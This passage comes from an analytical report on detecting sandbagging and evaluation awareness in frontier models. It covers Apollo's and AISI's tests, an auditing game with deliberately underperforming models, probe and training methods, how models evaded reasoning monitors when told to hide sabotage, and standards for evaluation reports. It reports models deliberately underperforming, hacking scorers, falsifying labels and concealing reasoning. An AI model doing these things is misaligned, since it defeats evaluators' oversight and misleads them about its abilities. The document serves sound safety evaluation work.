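The gap between 52 per cent and zero also shows a weakness in the control. Apollo wanted the two conditions to differ in the incentive, but adding it also made the situation look much more like a test. If the incentive lowered the score and the suspicion of a test raised it, the two effects could cancel out. The o3 test with two versions, one in which a high score blocks deployment and one in which a low score does, has a better control. Both versions contain a threat, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the incentive.

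### Apollo's later tests in 2026

Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark in May and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. In July, OpenAI published Apollo's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's accuracy did not drop when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. It stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint.

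Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI cautions against taking the lower figure as reassurance, since the awareness may only have become less visible. In a different sandbagging assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70 per cent of samples. A high score is hard to interpret in such a case, since the model may have been responding to a goal that the evaluator never set.

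Awareness rates from different reports are also hard to compare. Apollo's overall rate for GPT-5.5 was 22.1 per cent in that model's own system card, 43 per cent in the card for GPT-5.6 and 27.7 per cent in the card for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure applies to a particular reasoning setting, and the checkpoint or mix of tests may also have differed. An awareness rate is therefore useful mainly for comparison with another that the evaluator measured in the same way.

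OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a three-day test by Apollo, which had readable reasoning traces for two of those days. Apollo found stated evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Given how common this awareness was and how short the test was, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The card's summary gives no score for a sandbagging test.

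In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. A test of 100 runs would probably have missed this.

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehave much less in tests, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR believes traditional pre-release tests cannot determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

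### Four ways to look for hidden ability

Apollo compared the model's scores under different incentives and read its reasoning. Evaluators with more access can also examine the model's internal activity or train it further.

| Method | What it assumes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores across incentives | The model notices the incentive and would act on it during a test | Ordinary use of the model |
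| Read reasoning traces | The model must reason about underperforming, and does so legibly | Full reasoning traces |
| Probe the model's internals | Deliberate underperformance leaves a recognisable internal pattern | The model's internal activity, usually through a copy of its weights |
| Train the model further | Correct solutions are available, and the model does not resist the training | Permission and equipment to train the model |

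Comparing a model's performance under different incentives takes the least effort of these methods and requires no theory of how the model works. It fails if the model sandbags regardless of the incentive, or if the model detects the comparison and performs well in both conditions. Evaluators can also try different prompts and look for unexpected gains in performance, which requires no more access to the model than comparing incentives does.

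A reasoning trace can reveal a plan to sandbag that doesn't show in the final answer, as it did with o3's chemistry answers. The evaluator has to assume that the model cannot carry out such a plan without writing it down.

A **probe** is a simple statistical classifier that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity. To build one for deception, an evaluator records this activity while the model makes honest and dishonest statements on instruction, then trains the probe to distinguish the two. The probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it may learn a pattern specific to those statements instead of one common to deception.

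With further training, the evaluator tries to recover the missing ability instead of looking for signs of concealment. If training on a few correct examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. But models that weren't sandbagging also improve with training, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a model was sandbagging.

### An auditing game with known answers

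To learn how well such methods work, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that AISI ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on at least one test, which the red team could prove by restoring their full performance. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

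A blue team of similar size had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them. It received the models and their results on tests of reasoning, coding, hacking, science and noughts and crosses. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

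The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to put both sandbagging models at 90 per cent or more and every harmless model at 50 per cent or less. It also had to support its accusations with evidence the referee found clear enough.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
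| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin would have gotten two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. Taylor and colleagues note that the rules for winning probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its estimates.

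The test also produced false alarms. Yew was a small, harmless model with extra parts that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An automated reviewer accused Baobab of sandbagging partly because its score of 49.9 per cent was so close to 50, which the reviewer treated as a sign of careful calibration.

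Prompts were no better at separating sandbagging models from harmless ones. The blue team tried sixteen unusual system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that an irrelevant prompt would help only a model that was holding back. Harmless models often improved just as much, and different models responded to different prompts. The team never found a principled way to tell which gains suggested sandbagging.

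The probes were the best method in the first phase. They gave raised deception readings for Cedar on many tests, more consistently than for any other model. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they failed on Oak. The blue team had no way to confirm what the probes had learned, so it gave them little weight and missed Cedar.

An evaluator would face the same choice in a real assessment, but without learning the answer afterwards. An alarming probe reading that nobody can explain is weak grounds for delaying a release, but a team that ignores every such reading will miss cases like Cedar.

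### Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

Training gave the clearest results of the exercise. The blue team repeatedly trained each suspect model on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply wherever it had been sandbagging, by roughly as much as the sandbagging had lowered them.

The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking test, the only one on which Oak sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same method would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose the sandbagging. Training Oak on the other tests did not reveal its hacking ability. An evaluator using this method therefore has to train the model on the kind of task it may be failing on purpose.

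Some harmless models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept it under suspicion. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly perfect scores because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. A gain can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Restoring Oak's full performance directly added only 13 points on the hacking test, so most of the 35-point gain did not come from hidden ability.

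These false alarms matter less for some claims than for others. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write exploits can train it and use the higher score without explaining why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this in the short term instead of relying on detection. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model deceives its testers still has to distinguish concealment from ordinary improvement from training, and the answer affects how far to trust the model in everything else.

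Further training also has practical limits. An open-ended research problem may have no known correct solution to train on, and training on another model's solutions can disrupt how a reasoning model thinks. A strategic model might also do well on tasks it recognises as training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

The exercise made detection hard because the red team trained the underperformance directly into the models. The models did not have to plan it in their reasoning, so their traces contained nothing suspicious, whereas traces might expose a natural case. Taylor and colleagues consider this setup realistic for a malicious developer but probably too pessimistic for current models. But the exercise may have been too easy in another way, because a model that sandbags to protect a goal could resist training more strongly than these did.

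The blue team did much better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. A method's success therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers choose.

### How far reasoning traces can be trusted

Reading reasoning traces is the method most available to outside evaluators who cannot examine or train a model. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors given the model's reasoning were much more reliable than those given only its actions, especially when they had the raw traces rather than summaries.

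GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, is harder to monitor in this way. OpenAI states that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, researchers told the models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent.

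AISI also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination may have inflated Astra's estimate. A short or empty reasoning trace is therefore less informative than it used to be.

OpenAI tested whether a monitor could detect sandbagging from a model's reasoning. It told two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A monitor specifically for sandbagging then read their reasoning on the questions they had got wrong on purpose. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor flagged nearly 100 per cent of these cases for GPT-5.6 Sol but less than 11 per cent for Astra. On a set of software tasks, it flagged none of Astra's cases.

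The first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system did even worse on WMDP. It had access to the answers as well as the reasoning, but caught almost no sandbagging by either model, whether or not the model was trying to hide it. A monitor looking for sandbagging detected it from GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, but the general monitor missed it. An evaluator who reports that monitoring raised no concerns should therefore explain what the monitor was looking for.

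The 11 per cent is a share of wrong answers, which is not the same as the share of sandbagging models that a monitor would catch. Suppose a model deliberately fails 60 of 400 questions. The monitor flags 10 per cent of those answers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the others. It would produce about 23 flags:

60 × 0.10 + 340 × 0.05 = 6 + 17 = 23

A model that tried its best on all 400 questions would produce about 20 flags. Chance typically moves that number by four or five, so the evaluator could not tell the two models apart. If the monitor caught every deliberate failure, the sandbagging model would produce 77 flags and the difference would be obvious.

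The Astra result supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI instructed the model to sandbag and to hide it, so the test measured Astra's ability to sandbag covertly rather than its tendency to do so. When OpenAI mentioned only that the model's reasoning was being monitored, its sandbagging did not become harder to detect. OpenAI also found that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

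In another test, however, mentioning a monitor was enough to make Astra's attacks harder to detect from its reasoning. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy service. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra did not know about the monitor, but far fewer when it did. Astra wrote no reasoning at all for some of the successful attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack, because breaking into a service is incriminating in itself.

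Sandbagging lacks this second source of evidence. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so an evaluator who cannot rely on the reasoning has little other evidence. OpenAI found that Astra could not secretly solve mathematics problems that required long reasoning while it worked on something else. A scheme that requires long reasoning would probably still show up in the traces, but a model needs very little reasoning to get a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose.

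OpenAI itself concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A plan to underperform in Astra's trace is still strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honest effort than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends mostly on what share of sandbagging models the test would catch. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model is sandbagging at 10 per cent before the test, and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of models that are not sandbagging. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be sandbagging and 900 would not.

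If the test catches 60 per cent of the sandbagging models, it misses 40 of them. It also clears 855 of the 900 honest ones. The chance that a model with a clean result is sandbagging is then

40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5 per cent

If the test catches only 20 per cent, it misses 80 sandbagging models, and the chance is

80 / (80 + 855) ≈ 8.6 per cent

The first test cuts the suspicion by more than half, while the second hardly changes it. The two clean results could look identical in a report. In general, if *p* is the probability of sandbagging before the test, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

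*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table applies the same reasoning to other detection rates, and to models that the test flags.

| Share of sandbagging models caught | Probability of sandbagging after a clean result | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the test flags sandbagging and honest models equally often, so its result is not evidence either way. Even with the best test in the table, a flagged model has roughly a one in three chance of being honest, because honest models are much more common than sandbagging ones in this example.

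The 10 per cent starting point is only an illustration, and nobody has a well-founded figure. Readers can put a different starting figure into the formula, but only if the report gives *d* and *f*.

Running several tests can help make up for a poor one if the tests are independent. A second clean result from an independent test that also catches 60 per cent would reduce the probability of sandbagging from 4.5 to about 1.9 per cent. Two tests that threaten the model with unlearning are not independent, because a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the other, so the second result adds very little. Combining different methods, such as a comparison of incentives and further training, is more likely to help.

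A report on a sandbagging test has to give the test's measured detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Without them, readers cannot tell how much a clean result should reduce their suspicion, if at all. The published account of Apollo's GPT-5.5 test gives neither. The positive results for other models show that such tests can catch some sandbagging, but not what share of it they catch.

Evaluators seldom know the detection rate for natural cases because they would have to count the cases the test missed, and a model that sandbags successfully looks like one that lacks the ability. The known natural cases are also a biased sample. Researchers often found them because the model described its plan in its reasoning, so a detection method based on reading a model's reasoning will do well on them and may fail on the rest.

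Researchers can create artificial cases of sandbagging by training or instructing models to underperform, but the rate measured on those cases may not carry over to models that underperform without such training or instructions. It may not even carry over to the next model, since it fell from nearly 100 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to less than 11 per cent with Astra.

There are also very few artificial cases. In each phase of AISI's final game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models. With one success in two attempts, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers would need roughly 100 sandbagging models to narrow it to 10 percentage points either side. Taylor and colleagues had four across both games, so they decline to estimate any rate.

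An evaluator who has only artificial cases of sandbagging should still report the detection rate on them, along with the number of cases, the model used and how researchers produced the underperformance. One detection in two cases gives a poor estimate of the test's accuracy, but reporting it at least shows readers how little anyone knows about that accuracy.

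## What evaluators are asked to write in their reports

OpenAI ends its playbook with six items that it wants future standards to require in reports on frontier systems when a system's abilities as an agent matter. The table applies these items to the agent that tries to exploit faults in 100 programs.

| Item | What OpenAI asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a capability ceiling or tests safeguards | The test estimates the most the agent can do |
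| Evaluation content | Enough about the tasks to show which skills, behaviours or failures they test | 100 small programs with one known fault each |
| Tested system | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Named version, highest reasoning setting, command line, no internet, cyber filters off |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, with the expected cost per success where it applies | One attempt per program, up to 10 million tokens and $40 each |
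| Elicitation methods | The harness choices that drew out the result, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim | A notes file, and prompts tuned on 30 other programs; real software is larger |
| Validity checks | How the evaluator looked for behaviour that could undermine the result, and how confirmed cases affected the scoring or interpretation | Reviewers read every pass and removed the hacked ones |

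The term "capability ceiling" could mislead an evaluator, because OpenAI's own advice is to call a score a lower bound if it was still rising when the budget ran out. An evaluator who claims a ceiling should therefore show that a larger budget and a better harness no longer raised the score.

The last item lists reward hacking, evaluation awareness, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and "other behaviors". It omits broken tasks, which are faults in the test rather than behaviour of the model. OpenAI calls broken tasks a standard validity risk elsewhere in the playbook, so evaluators should report on them too.

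### Why the effect on the score belongs in the report

Suppose the automatic scorer marks the agent as passing on 24 of the 100 programs. Reviewers read all 24 transcripts and find that in four the agent crashed the program without using the fault. If the evaluator writes only "we reviewed transcripts for reward hacking", readers cannot tell whether the published score still includes those four.

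A complete entry gives the method, the result and the effect on the score. For example, an evaluator might report that reviewers read every pass and found four hacks, and that counting these as failures lowered the score from 24 to 20. OpenAI explicitly asks for the effect, which can be large. In its example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

A validity threat can change how a score should be interpreted without changing the score. When Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in about half of its samples from GPT-5.5, the score stayed at 99.6 per cent but became weaker evidence of honest effort. OpenAI's phrase "scoring or interpretation" covers both kinds of effect. For sandbagging, the evaluator might discard the affected runs, use the score from a condition with no incentive to fail, or judge the test inconclusive. OpenAI does not specify which to do,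 so the evaluator has to state the choice in the report.

OpenAI allows one exception to the whole list, for "any security or confidentiality concerns". Some exception is necessary, since a full description of a successful attack could help attackers. But OpenAI does not say who decides what to leave out, or ask evaluators to indicate where they have left something out. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a check missing from the report was kept confidential or never carried out.

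### How other lists treat the same threats

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. The criteria are mainly for developers, but the paper recommends that any outside evaluators a developer hires fill in the parts they know best.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting framework based on a review of 52 papers. They also run a public database that combines published scores with information about the models and benchmarks and shows readers what is missing.

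The table compares these lists with OpenAI's and with the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). "Method" is how the evaluator looked for a problem, "result" is what the evaluator found, and "effect" is how the finding changed the score or its meaning.

| Threat | OpenAI | The Network | McCaslin and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
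|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Method, result and effect, including which successes the evaluator disqualified and why | Advice on prevention and detection; a record of problems and fixes | Not in the checklist | In the framework, as "gaming" |
| Contamination | Method and effect | A risk to consider when choosing a benchmark | Not in the checklist | In the framework |
| Refusals | Method, result and effect, including how many samples they compromised | Advice on detection; a record of whether safeguards were on | Result, such as the number of items refused | No heading of their own |
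| Evaluation awareness | Method and effect | Result and effect, if the model states its awareness | Not in the checklist | In the framework |
| Sandbagging | Method and effect | Not named | Not in the checklist | No heading of its own |

Of the four lists, only OpenAI's explicitly includes sandbagging. The Network's guide gives fuller advice on many practical matters but never uses the word "sandbagging". Its closest passage warns that evaluators who do too little elicitation may underestimate abilities that a model does not display under default settings. It recommends better prompts and settings, which may not help if a model is failing on purpose. An evaluator could follow the whole guide and publish a sandbagging model's low score without having checked for sandbagging. The omission is partly due to the guide's scope, which excludes tests of how models tend to behave.

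The Network says that if a model states that it is being tested, evaluators should report this alongside the results and discuss how it might affect the validity of the results. It warns that the absence of such statements does not rule out evaluation awareness, and that measuring unstated awareness is an open research problem. A careful evaluator would therefore write "the model never stated that it was being tested" rather than "the model was unaware of the test".

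The Network's request applies only when an evaluator observes stated awareness. If a report does not mention awareness, readers can't tell whether the evaluator searched every transcript and found none or never searched. OpenAI's request for the method removes this ambiguity, because the evaluator has to describe the search even if it found nothing.

The Network also asks evaluators to record much more than it asks them to publish. It asks them to keep full logs, the exact version of the code, every setting they tried and discarded, and any fault they fixed. It explicitly asks for only some information to appear in the report or alongside the results: the purpose of the evaluation, the reasoning setting, the statistical uncertainty and any stated awareness. The records would help an auditor who can obtain them, but the public sees only what the evaluator publishes.

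The Network repeatedly refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on automated benchmark tests, for more detail on choosing benchmarks, setting up a test and writing the code. The Network's own guide doesn't cover testing agents, but it lists the same draft among its sources on that topic. For cheating, it refers evaluators to a separate study by CAISI, the American testing centre.

STREAM covers these threats only briefly, partly because it deals with chemical and biological evaluations. Many of those benchmarks are sets of questions, which give a model fewer opportunities to tamper with the scorer than agent tasks do. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise the standard, and say that extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple. Extending it to agents would require new criteria for reward hacking and sandbagging.

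Ghosh and colleagues list "contamination, gaming & awareness" among the issues evaluators should address before running a test. But their database shows readers four other signals: whether the test could be rerun, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. None of these is specifically about reward hacking or awareness, so a score could rate well on all four even if the model had cheated throughout the test.

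### What OpenAI's list leaves out

OpenAI's six items do not include statistical uncertainty, but the Network asks for standard errors or confidence intervals, and McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the number of complete runs used to produce each figure. If the agent exploits 20 of 100 programs, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 29 per cent, so another agent that exploits 25 may be no better.

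The list also omits what result would have changed the evaluator's mind. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluator fixed these thresholds before running the test. An evaluator who sets them afterwards can choose them to suit the result. In their invented example, untrained science graduates score 60 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60 probably lacks expert skill, while a higher score calls for more testing.

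A model that fails on purpose will also score below 60, and evaluators who follow this rule will then report its low score as strong evidence of safety. A "rule out" threshold should therefore come with a check for sandbagging.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask whether the people involved disagreed about what the results meant, and how long the developer's safety team had to consider them before release. These questions matter most for borderline results, where a single confident conclusion can hide disagreement.

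A third omission concerns the evaluators themselves. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose six kinds of information that every report should contain:

- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will be out of date
- how they evaluated it
- what access to the model, time, money and computing power they had
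- how the developer chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

OpenAI's list covers the second and third of these fairly well, and part of the fourth. It has nothing on payment, selection or conflicts of interest. An evaluator paid by the developer it is testing could satisfy all six items without mentioning the payment. Staufer and colleagues do not single out the five validity threats among their six features. They refer evaluators to guidance on each type of test for the details of method, so their list complements OpenAI's but cannot replace it.

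The Network also asks evaluators to record which company ran the model and to compare early results with published scores. Providers' versions of the same model may differ in ability, because some providers compress the model to save computing power or limit how much text it can handle. A faulty copy may produce a surprisingly low score, which an evaluator could mistake for sandbagging.

McCaslin and colleagues also give a model report credit only for what it contains, even if the missing detail is in another paper. They explain that this gives readers all the evidence in one place and keeps important facts from being missed.

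### Which requirements are binding

Almost everything in these lists is advice. The main exception is the EU's Code of Practice, which applies only to developers that sign it. It affects outside evaluators only indirectly, when a signatory relies on their results.

According to the Network, the third appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These general terms cover the validity threats even where nobody names them. If an agent hacks the scorer, remembers the answers or fails on purpose, its score does not reflect the ability the evaluator meant to measure, so the result lacks internal validity. The Network treats evaluation awareness as a problem of external validity, because the clues that reveal a test are unlikely to appear in real use. A developer that has signed the Code would therefore find it hard to justify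 ignoring these threats, though a general validity requirement leaves more room for argument than a list of named checks.

Staufer and colleagues compared 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. They checked whether each required or recommended disclosing nine things: their six kinds of information, plus the evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limitations. Of the six national or regional frameworks they classed as regulation, only the EU's covered all nine. They assessed the EU's AI Act together with a draft of the Code and counted recommendations the same as requirements, so this result does not mean that EU law requires all nine.

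Of the 21 frameworks, only two called for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources, and eight called for disclosure of selection, payment or conflicts of interest. OpenAI's own policy called for neither. OpenAI's list of six items also mostly leaves out these subjects.

### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. A report received 2 points for covering a subject thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The average score across all nine subjects was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and for selection, payment and conflicts of interest (0.15).

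Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo and government institutes. These outside evaluators were somewhat more open overall, with published scores averaging 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the 13 reports by developers. But they disclosed almost nothing about their arrangements with developers. All seven reports scored zero on selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Four also scored zero on access and resources, and none scored 2 on that criterion.

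The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a thorough account of a bad test can score well. Twenty reports are also a small sample, and all of them predate OpenAI's list, so they cannot show whether the list has improved anything.

Ghosh and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with a database of about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Each row in the table gives the share of cases missing that item.

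| Missing item | Cases examined | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| At least one setting needed to rerun the test | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% |
| Maximum length of the model's output | The same combinations | 95.6% |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | The same combinations | 93.9% |
| The plan and limits for an agent's run | Those combinations that tested agents | 100% |
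| A result from a second organisation | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |

The row on agents is most relevant to OpenAI's list, which asks for the harness and the budget. No agent result in this database came with the plan and limits of the run. Leaving these out can hide a lot. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, no model finished one of its cyber ranges with a budget below 30 million tokens.

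For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database had results from both the developer and a third party. The third-party entries contained on average 16.6 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' entries contained none.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how fully each benchmark was documented, using a list of 28 fields. The median was 10.7 per cent, or three fields. This probably overstates how poorly benchmarks are documented, because the database takes its descriptions from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore had no card, and some of its missing information may be in a paper that the system had not processed. Developers may also have published the missing settings in sources that the database does not use.

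In 94 of the 181 groups of results where more than one organisation tested the same thing, the results differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold. Unless reports give the settings, a reader cannot tell whether a difference comes from the harness, the prompt, chance or an error.

McCaslin and colleagues describe similar failings without giving a rate of compliance. Some developers claim that a model performs "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. Some publish results only for models with safeguards, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. It is often unclear whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak elicitation. OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret such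 a change only if the developer documents it well.

The headline figures from these studies show that reports often omit even basic settings, which are much easier to write down than the results of a sandbagging test. None of the figures measures how many evaluators checked for sandbagging or evaluation awareness.

### Two evaluations from 2026 against the list

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a hard test for OpenAI's list because reward hacking affected the result so strongly. The table compares what METR published with the six items on the list.

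| Item | What METR published | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A time horizon at 50 per cent reliability, and a judgement that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art | Present, but the two rest on different evidence |
| Evaluation content | Tasks graded by how long they take a human expert, some with hidden tests | Present in outline |
| Tested system | GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness that METR also used for other public models | Present for the model and harness |
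| Budget | Six attempts at each task under METR's usual procedure, about 1,000 runs in all | Present for attempts |
| Elicitation methods | A warning that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence cheating | Vague, since a warning does not show how far other wording would move the score |
| Validity checks | Three estimates under three treatments of hacked runs, and an example of a hack | Strong on reward hacking |

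The validity entry does what OpenAI asks, because readers can see how much the estimate depends on the treatment of hacked runs. But the three estimates don't show whether the model was sandbagging, since a model that cheats to raise its score on one task could still deliberately underperform on another.

The claim is harder to assess because METR's judgement about the state of the art rests partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. To check that judgement, a reader would need the same six items for OpenAI's scores. An evaluator's conclusion can depend on the developer's evidence even when the evaluator documents its own test well.

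OpenAI's summary of Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra, published in the model's system card in September 2026, has different strengths. It gives the rate of stated evaluation awareness at two reasoning settings and the number of days on which Apollo could read the model's reasoning. It also explains how the awareness limited what Apollo could conclude, which is a good example of an effect that doesn't change the scores.

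The budget is vaguer, since three days of testing could produce a few hundred samples or many thousands, depending on the tasks and the computing power. The summary gives no score for a sandbagging test, so a reader cannot tell whether Apollo skipped the test for lack of time or ran it and got a result that OpenAI left out. OpenAI's list should require a sentence stating which of the named threats the evaluator did not check for.

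### Whether checklists lead to box-ticking

One objection to these lists is that evaluators will learn to satisfy them without telling readers anything useful. "We checked for sandbagging and found none" appears to meet OpenAI's last item, but it could describe a month of work or a keyword search. A long list might even do harm by making a weak test look rigorous or taking time away from testing.

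McCaslin and colleagues' first design goal was to avoid "superficial compliance." They dropped items whose value to readers was unclear and replaced vague questions with specific ones. For example, they prefer to ask whether the report describes the question-writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than "Does it describe how the test was developed?", which is easy to answer without saying much. To see whether readers would apply the criteria consistently, they had five people use a draft to score two real model reports, and then clarified the wording.

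They also handle confidential information more carefully than OpenAI does. An evaluator may leave out sensitive details only if it confirms in the report that an independent body, such as a government institute, has received them and provided a statement about them. This makes it harder to use secrecy as an excuse for a missing check.

They acknowledge that their criteria measure only reporting, so a report can satisfy all 28 even if the evaluation was badly flawed. They hope full disclosure will let outsiders notice the flaws. This works for a missing human baseline, which any reader can spot, but less well for sandbagging, because few readers can tell a good sandbagging test from a bad one.

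Ghosh and colleagues accept more of the objection. They argue that forms and checklists are tiring to fill in, duplicate work evaluators have already done for model reports, and are not widely used. Their database therefore collects information automatically from existing sources. It accepts incomplete entries and gives no grades or pass marks, so the only pressure on evaluators is that readers can see what is missing.

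This approach reduces the incentive to write empty sentences, but it depends on what evaluators have already published. Software that collects temperature settings from results files can't collect the number of hacked runs if nobody counted them. Someone has to ask evaluators to look for the threats that take human judgement to find.

Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reports take time that small organisations and urgent evaluations may not have, and that evaluators can make false statements on a form. They reply that other fields also face false statements and deal with them through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, for which an explicit statement is a useful first step. If an evaluator writes that it has no financial ties to the developer, for example, others can investigate that claim.

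The most useful of these replies is to demand specific questions, which applies equally well to OpenAI's last item. The table uses invented figures to contrast empty answers with informative ones for the hacking agent.

| Threat | Answer that ticks the box | Answer that a reader can use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | "We reviewed transcripts." | Reviewers read all 24 passes and disqualified four, which lowered the score to 20. |
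| Contamination | "The tasks are private." | We wrote the programs after the model's training ended, and it could not describe any of the faults before seeing the code. |
| Refusals | "The model refused some tasks." | It refused 25 tasks. A version with reduced safeguards solved six of them. |
| Evaluation awareness | "We saw little awareness." | The model stated that it was being tested in 12 of 100 transcripts. It may have recognised the test in others. |
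| Sandbagging | "We found no sandbagging." | It scored 20 when told that a high score would lead to retraining, and 21 when not. The same comparison caught three of five models that we had trained to sandbag. |

The informative answers are only a sentence or two longer, which fits McCaslin and colleagues' experience that evaluators can meet many criteria in a few sentences. Nearly all of the extra work is in running the checks. The last answer takes by far the most work because the evaluator needs five models known to sandbag. An evaluator without them should write that the detection rate is unknown.

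## What developers are asked to provide, and who controls publication

An evaluator can run only the checks that the developer makes possible. Suppose an agent exploits 20 of 100 programs and the evaluator wants to know whether it held back. The evaluator can compare the agent's scores under different incentives with ordinary access to the model, but most other checks need something only the developer has.

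| What the developer supplies | What the evaluator can check with it | The likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation guidance | Whether a better harness raises the score | Blaming the model for a poor harness |
| A version with fewer refusals | Whether the model can do the tasks it declined | Treating a refusal as inability |
| Raw reasoning traces | Whether the model planned to fail, or recognised the test | Taking a deliberate failure for an honest one |
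| Checkpoints | Whether a skill disappeared during training | Assuming the model never had the skill |
| Training information | Whether the training data contained the tasks, and whether the developer trained the model to underperform | Mistaking memory for skill, or a trained failure for a natural one |
| Time | Whether a surprising result survives a second look | Publishing a score that contains an undiscovered fault |

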